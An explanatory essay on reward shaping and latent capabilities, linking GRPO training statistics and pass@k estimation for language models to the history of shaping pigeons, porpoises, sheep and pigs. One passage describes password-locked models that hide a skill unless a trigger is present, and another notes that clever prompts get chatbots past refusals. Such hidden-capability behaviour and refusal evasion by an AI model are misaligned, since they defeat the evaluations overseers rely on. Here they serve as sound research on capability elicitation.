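# Reward shaping to elicit rare behaviours, and what they show about latent capabilities

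## Reinforcement, rare behaviour and what counts as a capability

Shaping trains a learner to do routinely what it almost never did before. The trainer first rewards rough approximations of the behaviour and then, as the learner improves, only closer ones. The psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced the method with pigeons, including one that learned to bowl, and animal trainers, therapists and machine-learning researchers have since adapted it. Trainers need it because they can reward only what a learner does, and some behaviours are so rare at first that a trainer would wait indefinitely for them to occur.

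That leaves open what the learner could do beforehand. It may have had the ability all along, and training only made it visible. Training may instead have built the ability from simpler ones, or the learner may still lack it and have picked up a behaviour that only resembles it. Psychologists face this question when they train an animal to pass a test of self-recognition. AI developers face it when they train a language model (a program that produces text, like those behind chatbots) to find out whether it has a dangerous skill that ordinary testing missed.

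### Learning from rewards

In psychology, reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. A food pellet reinforces a rat's lever-pressing if the rat presses more often once pressing brings pellets. The rule that ties the consequence to the behaviour is called the contingency, and a trainer shapes behaviour by gradually tightening that rule. To teach lever-pressing, the trainer may feed the rat at first for turning towards the lever, then only for walking up to it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pushing it all the way down. Shaping relies on natural variation in behaviour. A rat that often approaches the lever will sometimes bump it, so rewarding one step makes the rat more likely to perform the next by chance.

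In machine learning, the reward is a number instead of food. An algorithm uses this number to adjust the learner's policy, which is the probability it gives each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of each successive word or fragment, so almost every possible answer has some probability, however small.

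Suppose developers want to train a model on mathematics problems. They start from a base model, meaning the model as it was before the training under discussion. For each problem the training software draws several answers at random from the policy, a checking program scores each one (1 if the result is right, 0 if it is wrong), and the algorithm shifts the model's internal parameters so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. In the simple form that *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) sets out, an answer with score R gets the weight

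A = (R − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

and the update pushes the logarithm of that answer's probability up or down in proportion to A.

If one of eight answers is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If four are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general rule that a correct answer's weight equals the square root of the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. A success that is rare in its group therefore changes the model more than a common one does, which helps to make rare behaviour common, provided that the behaviour occurs at all.

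When all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the weight to zero. The group therefore contributes nothing to the update, because the scores don't distinguish a nearly correct answer from nonsense. The same happens when all eight are right. If p is the chance that one answer succeeds and g is the group size, the chance of such an uninformative group is (1 − p)^g + p^g. For a success rate of 1% and a group of eight, this is about 92%. At a success rate of one in a million, only one group in 125,000 contains a success.

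Uninformative groups are common in real training runs. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that they made up 85% of all groups at the worst point of training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a standard run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, in which 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical scores. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. Groups in which every answer was right also have identical scores, so part of the rise may come from problems the model had already mastered.

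A reward can also stay at zero when the model is able to solve the problem, for example because it writes the answer in a form that the checker cannot parse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, advises checking first whether the scores within groups vary at all, whether the code that extracts the final answer works, and how the training rewards correct formatting.

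### A target six steps away

Suppose, as an idealised case, that a target behaviour consists of six steps in a fixed order, and that the learner gets each step right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The learner then completes the whole sequence with probability 0.1⁶, so a trainer who rewards only the finished sequence will wait about a million attempts, on average, before having anything to reward.

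Now suppose the trainer rewards the first step alone until the learner takes it with probability 0.9, then requires the first two steps, and so on. The first step appears after about 10 attempts on average. Once it is reliable, an attempt includes both the first and second steps with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second step appears after about 11 more. The other four steps take about 12, 14, 15 and 17 attempts to appear, which brings the total for all six to about 80. This total leaves out the attempts needed to strengthen each step from 0.1 to 0.9, which depend on how fast the learner learns. Even if strengthening took 500 attempts per step, the whole programme would take just over 3,000. At the end, the learner completes the sequence with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53% of the time. Making each step nine times more likely has made the whole sequence about half a million times more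 likely.

The saving depends on generous assumptions. The trainer must know the steps and recognise each one when it happens, the steps must lead to the target, and strengthening one must not weaken another. Recognising the steps is a particular problem in reward shaping, the machine-learning practice of adding intermediate rewards to a task whose real reward comes rarely or late.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used four reinforcement learning algorithms to train a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct path, and all four algorithms failed to teach it one. Two of the four were designed to give credit for intermediate steps. They estimate the value of a step by continuing from it many times and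 counting how often the continuation succeeds, so when no continuation succeeds, every step gets zero credit. When stronger models generated the continuations for one of these methods, half or more of the steps received non-zero credit, but training still failed, and the model's answers often decayed into repeated characters or words. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four algorithms worked.

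Making half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes, did work on the large graphs, without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier problem mattered. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which is useless on graphs with ten. When their paths were only two nodes long, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. An easier task seems to help when solving it exercises the skill that the harder task needs, and a trainer's approximations have to meet much the same condition. The evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, though Prakash and Buvanesh expect the result to carry over to others.

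### Counting rare successes

Finding out what a learner could do before training requires estimating small probabilities. For language models, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% success rate will usually fail if it is tested once, but its pass@256 is about 92%.

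In practice nobody knows p. The tempting shortcut is to draw some answers, take the fraction that are correct and put it into the formula in place of p, but this underestimates pass@k on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. One draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

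pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With one correct answer among 200 and k = 100, half of the selections miss it and the estimate is 50%, whereas the shortcut would give 39%. The estimator assumes that the n answers are independent draws and, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, it becomes unstable unless n is reasonably large relative to k.

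Chen and colleagues applied the measure to Codex, a model trained on public computer code, using 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three sample problems, Codex succeeded in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. A single attempt at the hardest of these would nearly always fail, but 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of including at least one success.

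Even when a model has a high pass@k, someone still has to pick the right answer out of the k samples. Chen and colleagues tested 100 programs per problem from a further-trained version of Codex and found at least one that worked for 77.5% of problems. When they instead chose, without testing, the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it worked for 44.5% of problems. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a wider spread of answers makes any one attempt less accurate but raises the chance that one of many is right.

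Averages over a set of problems can also mislead. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% on a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem (k = 100), the first model scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%.

If a behaviour never occurs in n independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its true rate of about 3/n. A behaviour with rate p is absent from all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A thousand trials without a success therefore rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. The untrained learner in the six-step example succeeds once in a million attempts, a rate 3,000 times lower than that bound, and it would take about three million failed attempts to bring the bound down to its true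 rate. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so a thousand failures with one wording of a question put no limit on the success rate with another.

### What it means to have a capability

A measured rate of this kind is a propensity, which is how often a system behaves in a given way under stated conditions. A capability is what the system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. The difference is clearest in chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a chatbot may almost never write abuse when a user asks for it plainly, yet write it fluently in reply to a cleverly worded prompt. It still has the capability to write abuse, even though its propensity to do so under ordinary conditions is close to zero. A capability that a system rarely or never displays under ordinary conditions is a latent capability.

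Saying which conditions are suitable is difficult. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines capabilities in terms of prompts. In its terms, a system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer or an auditor if some prompt brings it out but that person does not know the prompt.

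Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may be hard to find. They then built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so that they could be certain the hidden skill was there. They deliberately exclude from their definition of a capability any skill that no prompt brings out but a little further training would, even though anyone able to retrain the model could use it.

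A philosophical tradition going back to the early twentieth century analyses human abilities with a conditional, so that a person can do something if she would do it when she tried. The same analysis extends to machine-learning models. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. Here, a model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, whether or not the model has an inner life. A behavioural test for this is whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways.

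The test is meant to catch answers that are correct by accident. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, the reply is still 57, so the first answer was no evidence that the model can add. Memorised test answers fail for a similar reason, because they don't help with new questions. In shaping, a learner rewarded for the outward form of a response may be doing something quite different from what that response normally indicates, and only a change in the situation will distinguish the two.

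The conditional analysis also separates two kinds of failure that a success rate combines. The learner in the six-step example might aim at the target every time but get each step wrong nine times in ten, in which case it lacks the ability. Or it might almost always attempt something else, but complete the sequence easily on the rare occasions when it aims at the target. Both learners could have the same success rate of one in a million. Prompts or a little training should change the second learner much faster than the first, and researchers often treat a quick response to training as indirect evidence that the ability was already there.

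Defining a capability as something a model would succeed at if it tried has a known weak point. If training had made a model refuse a task under every possible prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. But most people would say it had lost the ability, because nothing could get it to try. Philosophers have found the same problem with people who could do something if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try, and have proposed changes to the definition. For present models the case is hypothetical, since people keep finding prompts that get around refusals.

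### Elicitation and creation

Elicitation uses prompting, repeated sampling or training to bring out a capability that a system already has. Capability creation is training that enables a system to do something it could not practically do before. Researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins, mostly over how to classify training.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classifies capabilities by the method needed to produce them. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (direct intervention in the model's internal workings) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is easy to apply, but it counts a skill that appears after a handful of training examples as absent beforehand, just like one that takes months of training.

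Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look instead at what the base model could reach. They observe that a language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero, so a nonzero probability is too weak a standard. They use accessible support instead, which is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Some of these behaviours lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling finds them reliably. Others lie in "tails", where they are rare in a single attempt but appear over many. A third group lies beyond these, behind "barriers", and the model can reach it only through a series of improbable intermediate steps. On this view, training that makes a tail behaviour common is elicitation, however much it raises test scores, and Li and Liu give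 a formula for how such training reweights what the base model already does. Training that gets the model past a barrier is more plausibly creation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use almost the same arithmetic as the six-step example but conclude that sharpening existing steps can produce a genuinely new capability. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, so its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, that chance rises to about 17%. They treat a problem as beyond a model when its success rate is below about 2.3% (the rule of three applied to 128 failed attempts) and as within its reach from 12.5% (one expected success in eight attempts). By these thresholds, the five-step problem goes from unsolvable to solvable.

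The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the lower threshold. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would produce at least one correct solution in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Someone who can run a thousand attempts and check them with a program can therefore already use the untrained model to solve the problem, and Li and Liu would have good reason to place it in the tail, but the model almost always fails for someone who needs an answer on the first try. Li and Liu accept that their categories depend on the base model, the sampling method, the means of checking and the budget.

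Part of the dispute is therefore about words, but it is a factual question whether practice on simpler tasks lets a model succeed at harder ones that it never managed before. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiments, one of the stronger models trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it found the right path in about 65% of graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, where the untrained model had earned no reward. Those who hold that the ability was latent have to say what prompt or number of attempts would have revealed it in the untrained model, and those who hold that training created it have to show that no practical prompt or number of attempts would have done so.

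## Pigeons taught to bowl and porpoises rewarded for new actions

The first behaviour that Skinner shaped by hand was a pigeon's sideways swipe at a wooden ball. In 1943 he and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, were working on a wartime project on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. They decided to teach a pigeon to bowl by using its beak to knock a small ball down a miniature alley into toy pins. They put the ball in front of the pigeon and waited to reward the first swipe with food, but the pigeon didn't swipe. Tired of waiting, they began to reward anything remotely like a swipe, at first perhaps just a glance at the ball, and then only movements closer to the final form. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box.

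Skinner later wrote that "the result amazed us" and that Breland was so impressed that he gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially (reproduced in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, 2022).

The surprise may seem odd, because Skinner had already written about successive approximation. The experiments in *The Behavior of Organisms* (Skinner, 1938) usually used a box with a lever that a rat could press for food. One chapter dealt with what he called the differentiation of a response, which means rewarding only some versions of it, such as more forceful presses, until the animal's typical press changes. He also raised the number of presses required for each pellet. Some rats came to press 192 times per pellet, or roughly 1,400 times an hour, while two never got beyond 64 presses per pellet. In *A day of great illumination*, the psychologist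 Gail Peterson (2004) points out that the equipment had always delivered the food in these studies, and that Skinner had never shaped a response by hand before the session in the mill.

In his earlier experiments, Skinner started with a rat that already pressed a lever, and he could reward only what the lever and its switch registered, which in practice meant presses of a certain force, length or number. A person watching a pigeon can also reward a glance, a step or a turn of the head, and can change the rule from one second to the next. This let Skinner start from behaviour that had almost nothing in common with the target.

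Skinner was confident of the method well before he tried it. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, he gave the impression in a 1937 article that he had shaped rats' lever-pressing by hand, but admitted some forty years later that he had not, though he "was sure it could be done". His 1951 article on teaching animals, the first to use the word "shaping" in print, described how to get a dog to raise its head and dance, though he had probably never done that either. A writer from *LOOK*, a popular American magazine, then brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall.

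Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded Agnes, a Dalmatian, for lifting her head above one stripe, then above a higher one. The photographer's flash signalled that meat was coming, so each photograph recorded a step that had earned a reward. The training took twenty minutes. Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky, because Dalmatians jump a great deal without any training, and the stripes, which Skinner had put up to help him judge heights, may have given the dog something to jump at. If so, the demonstration showed how fast a trainer can redirect something a dog already does, but it is weaker evidence that shaping can build a new behaviour.

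### Whether the behaviour starts from nothing

Skinner made the stronger claim that shaping can produce complicated acts that an animal would otherwise never perform. He held that the final response is very improbable at the start, and that its probability may in some cases be zero. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 6* quotes his comparison of shaping to sculpture. The finished figure looks entirely new, but one can follow it back to the original lump of clay through stages "as small as we wish".

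If the starting probability is zero, waiting longer doesn't help. Pass@k is then zero for every k, and the behaviour isn't latent by any measure that counts successes. But a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the probability, and Skinner and his students gave up waiting too soon to know whether the pigeon would have swiped at the ball the next day.

The answer also depends on how narrowly one describes the act. The pigeon had presumably never sent a ball down an alley, but it had certainly turned its head sideways and struck at things with its beak. Shaping relies on such existing behaviours. Staddon writes in *Teaching* that a teacher has to find behaviours in the learner's repertoire that can serve as precursors of the target, and that in Darwinian terms this means understanding variation rather than selection.

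Shaping can seem to create a behaviour that the animal may already have been able to perform. One example is pecking at a spot on the wall, the standard response in pigeon laboratories. Skinner described shaping it in much the same way as a rat's lever-press, from a first turn towards the spot to contact with it. A hungry bird usually got there in two or three minutes, while an experimenter who waited for the first peck without shaping might wait for days or weeks. But Skinner noticed that although the approach to the spot changed gradually, the peck itself usually appeared fully formed, and he allowed that it might be innate.

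Later work supported him on this. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit up a key (a small disc on the wall) and then delivered grain, whether or not the pigeon had done anything. Of their 70 birds, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pecking didn't reliably appear in control groups where the light did not come before the food. Nobody had rewarded any approximation to a peck.

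*Pigeon in a Box* quotes the psychologist Charles Ferster, who wrote that the pigeon comes to the experimenter with a "well-tailored response". He thought this made pecking ideal for measuring how often an animal responds but very unsuitable for studying how the form of a response changes.

A lit key that predicts food is enough to make a pigeon peck, so the ability to peck was latent in the full sense, and shaping only brought it out sooner. But no comparable conditions seem to make an untrained pigeon bowl. The pigeon could already make the beak and neck movements, but it apparently needed training to combine them into a swipe that sends a ball towards pins.

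We can also look for a simpler condition that produces the behaviour in other animals. In *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, Fernandez (2020) worked with sheep that fled from people and refused to eat in front of them. He wanted them to let a trainer brush them, and divided this into steps, from facing the trainer to standing still under the brush. As a control for the effect of food alone, he threw a piece to one sheep, Oatis, every 15 seconds during a trial, whatever Oatis was doing. By the third session, Oatis was completing 90–100% of the steps, including the brushing. When Fernandez stopped the food, most of the steps quickly became less frequent, and they returned when he resumed it.

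Fernandez suggests that the food may have reduced the sheep's fear. Oatis had also been moved away from the other sheep, whose flight may have made him flee before. Either way, Oatis could evidently stand still for a brush all along. If Fernandez had started with shaping, it would probably have worked, and he might well have concluded that it had taught Oatis to stand still.

### Choosing the steps

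A second sheep, Fauna, did need shaping. During ten sessions of food at fixed intervals, she rarely approached and ate only 10% of the food that Fernandez threw at the start of trials. Because food wouldn't work as a reward, he at first clicked a clicker and walked away when she moved towards him. She was soon moving towards him on 90% of trials, and he then required her to stand within 3 metres of him, and later within 1.5 metres. After about thirty sessions she was eating regularly in his presence, and he switched to rewarding her with food.

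Fernandez then tried to skip ahead, from standing within 1.5 metres to eating from his hand. This failed for two sessions, in which Fauna came as close as she had before and then left. He went back to adding one step at a time, and by the end she let him brush her in 29 of 30 trials. Her son Forrest, who shared the enclosure but got no reward for approaching, mostly stayed away. The study is small, with one trained animal and one companion, but it is unusual in recording every step. Fernandez notes that people often regard shaping as more art than science.

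At each step, the trainer must decide how much to require for a reward. Keeping the requirement easy for too long reinforces an approximation that the animal will later have to give up. If the requirement becomes too hard, the animal stops earning rewards and the behaviour declines, which psychologists call extinction. A good requirement is one that the animal already meets on some attempts but fails on most.

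Percentile schedules turn this advice into a rule. The psychologist John Platt developed them in the 1970s, and Gregory Galbicka argued in 1994, in *Shaping in the 21st Century*, that trainers and therapists should use them outside the laboratory. The trainer decides what share w of responses to reward, keeps a record of the last m responses, and ranks them from lowest to highest on whatever scale matters. The next response earns a reward if it exceeds the k-th lowest of those m, where

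k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

Suppose a trainer wants to reward 30% of responses and keeps a record of the last nine. Then m = 9 and w = 0.3, so k = 10 × 0.7 = 7, and a response must beat the seventh lowest of the last nine. If a dog's last nine head lifts reached 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 27, 29, 31 and 34 centimetres, the next one must go above 29. The trainer then adds the new lift to the record, drops the oldest and recalculates the requirement.

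The formula can be derived by ranking the past values. Nine values divide the scale into ten gaps: one below the lowest, eight between neighbours, and one above the highest. If the animal's behaviour isn't changing and its responses don't depend on one another, the next response is equally likely to fall into any gap. Three gaps lie above the seventh value, so the chance of a reward is 3 in 10. In general, the chance is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), and setting this equal to w and solving for k gives the formula.

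The requirement therefore rises as the animal improves and falls when it gets worse, so the trainer doesn't have to guess how fast to raise it. At a reward rate of 30%, the chance of ten unrewarded responses in a row is only about 3%, so the behaviour is unlikely to die out for lack of food. The trainer also doesn't need to know how the responses are distributed, because the rule uses only their ranks.

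The percentile rule still makes fairly strong assumptions. Steadily improving responses will beat recent ones more than 30% of the time, and a tiring animal's responses will do so less often. Frequent ties make the ranking ambiguous. Above all, the trainer must be able to put every response on one scale. This is easy for the height of a dog's head, and if the target is a particular value, the trainer can rank responses by how close they are to it. For the bowling pigeon, the trainer would have to decide whether a step towards the ball ranks above a sideways jerk of the head further away. The rule controls only how quickly the standard rises on the trainer's chosen scale, and a badly chosen scale can lead the animal away from the target.

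### How fast to tighten

Once the route is settled, the requirement can tighten quickly at first and slowly later, or the other way round. Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, tested which works better with 54 undergraduates who had to find an invisible circle on a computer screen. A click close enough to the circle's centre produced a pleasant tone, and any other click an unpleasant one. The radius for a pleasant tone started at 400 pixels and shrank after every rewarded click, reaching the target's own radius of 100 pixels after ten rewards. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a random click would land in the starting circle about 24% of the time and in the target about 1.5%.

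After n rewards the radius was

r(n) = 400 − 300 × (1 − e^(bn)) / (1 − e^(10b))

and the number b set the shape of the curve. With b = −0.3 the circle shrank quickly at first, with b = 0.3 it shrank slowly at first, and with b close to zero it lost 30 pixels each time. After five rewards the three radii were about 155, 345 and 250 pixels. Each student completed 45 searches in random order, 15 with each curve, and nobody told them that the rule was changing. A search ended after ten consecutive clicks in the target or after 50 clicks in all.

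| How the circle shrank | Average clicks per search | Clicks relative to steady shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly at first | 23.4 | 8% fewer |
| Steadily | 25.5 | – |
| Slowly at first | 27.3 | 7% more |

The relative figures come from the statistical model that Berardi and colleagues fitted. Their confidence intervals exclude equality with steady shrinking in both cases. The curves ranked in the same order on a second measure, the share of clicks inside the target as the search went on. A successful search ended with ten hits, so a gap of four clicks between the fastest and slowest curves is a sizeable part of the actual searching.

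The experiment was meant to check a computer simulation. In the simulation, an artificial organism produced a number from 0 to 999 at each step, and the program rewarded numbers in a range that gradually narrowed to 495–595. The researchers had run 574 versions of the narrowing rule 5,000 times each. Rapid early tightening did best in the simulation too, but only early in a run; steady tightening did better later. The simulated organism never settled completely on the target range, whereas in most searches the students ended up clicking inside the target every time. The experiment therefore supports the simulation's predictions about short runs but provides little evidence about long ones.

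The experiment also differs considerably from teaching a pigeon to bowl. The students already knew how to click, and the researchers had told them to look for a target, so the tones mainly helped them locate it. No group received tones only for clicks in the target itself, so the experiment can't show how much shaping helped, although in the simulation every form of shaping worked better than none.

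Early tightening can be quick if the learner still meets the new requirement now and then. In the experiment, the circle shrank only after a rewarded click, so failing students never faced a stricter rule, and even the steepest curve cut the radius by only about 82 pixels at the first step. Fauna had never taken food from a hand when Fernandez began to require it, so Fauna's refusal to jump ahead is weak evidence against tightening fast. Berardi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed curves can't respond to a relapse, such as an ex-smoker's bad week, which a percentile rule would handle by easing the requirement.

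### Rewarding whatever is new

All of these methods need a target. In the 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park in Hawaii found a way to get rare behaviour without one, which Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly described in *The Creative Porpoise* (1969). The animals were rough-toothed dolphins, which they called porpoises. To show audiences how training begins, the trainers decided to reward one of them, Malia, at each performance for an action that had never earned her a fish before. Within days she had used up the ordinary porpoise actions and began to produce ones that the staff had not seen in any porpoise, including a flip in the air, a glide with her tail out of the water and a skid along the floor of the tank.

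The team repeated the procedure with a second animal, Hou, and kept records over some thirty sessions. Hou was less inventive at first. She tended to repeat a fixed pattern of movements, and the trainers sometimes stepped in to shape a particular action. About halfway through the series, her behaviour changed abruptly. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist then working with dolphins in Hawaii, later wrote that in each of the first fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had earned fish in the session before. In the fifteenth, he wrote, she performed eight conspicuous actions, four of which nobody had ever observed in the species. To check that the new actions were unusual, the researchers asked current and former park staff to rank drawings of them by how often free-swimming porpoises did such things, and the rankings broadly agreed.

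Bateson thought Hou had learned a rule about the situation as a whole, that she had to do something new each time. If so, no single reward could have taught her the rule, because each reward followed one particular action, and that action brought no reward in the next session.

A porpoise's behaviour might also become more varied simply because rewards come irregularly, since animals tend to vary what they do when an expected reward fails to arrive. The Hawaiian study could not rule this out. Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer ruled it out in pigeons in their 1985 paper, *Variability Is an Operant*. In each trial, a pigeon made eight pecks, each on either a left or a right key, which allows 2⁸ = 256 sequences. In the hardest version, a sequence earned food only if it differed from every one of the previous 50. Choosing keys at random would succeed on (255/256)^50, or about 82%, of trials, and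 the pigeons succeeded on roughly two-thirds.

For comparison, Page and Neuringer used a yoked condition, in which food arrived on the same pattern of trials as before but no longer depended on what the bird pecked. The pigeons' sequences became much more repetitive. Irregular food therefore can't account for the earlier variety, which depended on the requirement to vary.

The birds probably weren't keeping track of their earlier sequences. When Page and Neuringer required more pecks per trial, the pigeons passed more often, although longer sequences should be harder to remember. Random pecking would produce this improvement. Four pecks allow only 16 sequences, so a random one differs from the last five about 72% of the time. With eight pecks, the figure is 98%. A pigeon can therefore meet a novelty requirement by pecking randomly, without recognising which sequences are new.

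In a 2012 article, *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, the behaviour analyst Per Holth questioned whether the porpoises had needed any such idea either. On the simpler account, an action that earned fish in one session earns nothing in the next and fades. Rarer actions then make up more of what the animal does, and the trainer rewards one of those. Suppose an action makes up 1% of a porpoise's activity, and the actions making up 95% of it disappear because they are no longer rewarded. If the animal stays as active as before, the rare action now makes up 20% of what it does, without ever having been rewarded. Withdrawing rewards, known as extinction, also tends to make the movements themselves more variable, which could produce combinations nobody had seen before.

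The difference between the yoked pigeons and those required to vary fits both sides of this dispute. Under the requirement to vary, a sequence that a bird repeats too soon always goes unrewarded, while in the yoked condition repetition is sometimes rewarded. The birds required to vary could therefore be learning to vary, or their repeated sequences could just keep losing strength. In another of their experiments, Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to vary their pecks under one colour of light and to repeat a fixed sequence under another, and the birds switched as the lights changed. That counts against the idea that variety is only an immediate reaction to missing food, but a long history of extinction under one of the colours might also produce this switching.

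Hou's sudden change is the best evidence for Bateson's reading, but it comes from one animal. Fourteen sessions in which the previously rewarded action no longer earned a reward would also have weakened many of her habits, and animals often show an abrupt burst of varied behaviour when rewards stop. A better test would be to put a trained porpoise in a new setting, with objects it has never handled, and watch its first few minutes there. If it had grasped the rule, it should avoid repeating itself from the start, before any action there has gone unrewarded, whereas an animal shaped only by selection should first run through its favourite actions.

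Whichever account is right, the procedure brought out actions that the trainers could not have specified in advance. To shape Malia's skid along the tank floor directly, someone would have had to think of it first. Instead, Malia varied her own behaviour, and the trainers only had to recognise when an action was new. She was evidently capable of these actions all along, but the staff had seen no sign of this in years of ordinary observation.

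### Trained acts that drift back

Keller Breland, who had been in the flour mill in 1943, and his wife Marian, another of Skinner's students, started a business training animals for shows and advertising. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. That year they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, which described cases in which shaping had worked but the trained behaviour later deteriorated.

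The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and drop them in for food. The pigs learned fast and were eager at first. Over weeks or months, each pig slowed down and began repeatedly dropping the coin, rooting it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. One pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and wasn't earning enough food to live on. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the rooting got worse. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box. The Brelands also tried to get chickens to stand still on a platform, but more than half began to scratch at it, so the trainers sold the act as a dancing chicken.

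Rooting and rubbing took more work than dropping a coin in a slot and delayed the food, so according to reinforcement theory they should have died out. These behaviours resemble what each species does with food: pigs root for it, raccoons handle it and dip it in water, and chickens scratch the ground. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift and described it as a clear failure of conditioning theory.

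Brown and Jenkins's experiment with pigeons suggests a mechanism for the drift. When a lit key regularly came before grain, the birds began to peck it, and in later experiments many pigeons kept pecking such a key even when each peck cancelled the food. The coins a pig carries also come before food. As the trainer rewards the pig more often, the coin becomes a stronger signal of food, and the pig becomes more inclined to treat it as food. The rewards that establish the trained act then also strengthen the behaviour that competes with it, which would explain why the drift begins after the animal has learned the task well.

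The pigs carried the coin less often as they drifted, but they had done it for weeks and nothing suggests that they had forgotten how. An observer in the second week and another in the fourth month would therefore have recorded very different rates for the same ability. Performance also depends on the object the animal has to handle. The Brelands got round the raccoon's habit by teaching it to put a basketball in a basket, since the ball was too big to rub and dip.

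## Pigeons and monkeys trained to pass the mirror test

By 1980 some psychologists had begun to treat an animal's behaviour in front of a mirror as evidence that it had a concept of itself. Skinner and two colleagues, Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza, thought a pigeon could learn the same behaviour through ordinary food rewards, and they were training pigeons to show this.

### Gallup's mark test

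The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the mirror test, also called the mark test, in 1970. Many animals, including chimpanzees at first, threaten or greet their reflections as if they had met a stranger of their own species. Gallup left each of four young chimpanzees alone with a mirror for 80 hours over ten days. *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986) reports that the social displays fell off sharply on the third day. The chimpanzees began to use the mirror to pick their teeth, make faces and groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. This convinced Gallup that they recognised themselves. According to Scientific American, he expected other scientists to be sceptical, so he devised a formal test.

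He anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. The dye had no smell and, once dry, could not be felt. After the animals had recovered, he watched them for 30 minutes without a mirror and saw them touch a mark only once. When he brought the mirror back, each chimpanzee touched the marks between four and ten times in 30 minutes, and some then inspected their fingers. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before the test did not touch the marks, and six macaques did not touch them even after 168 hours with a mirror.

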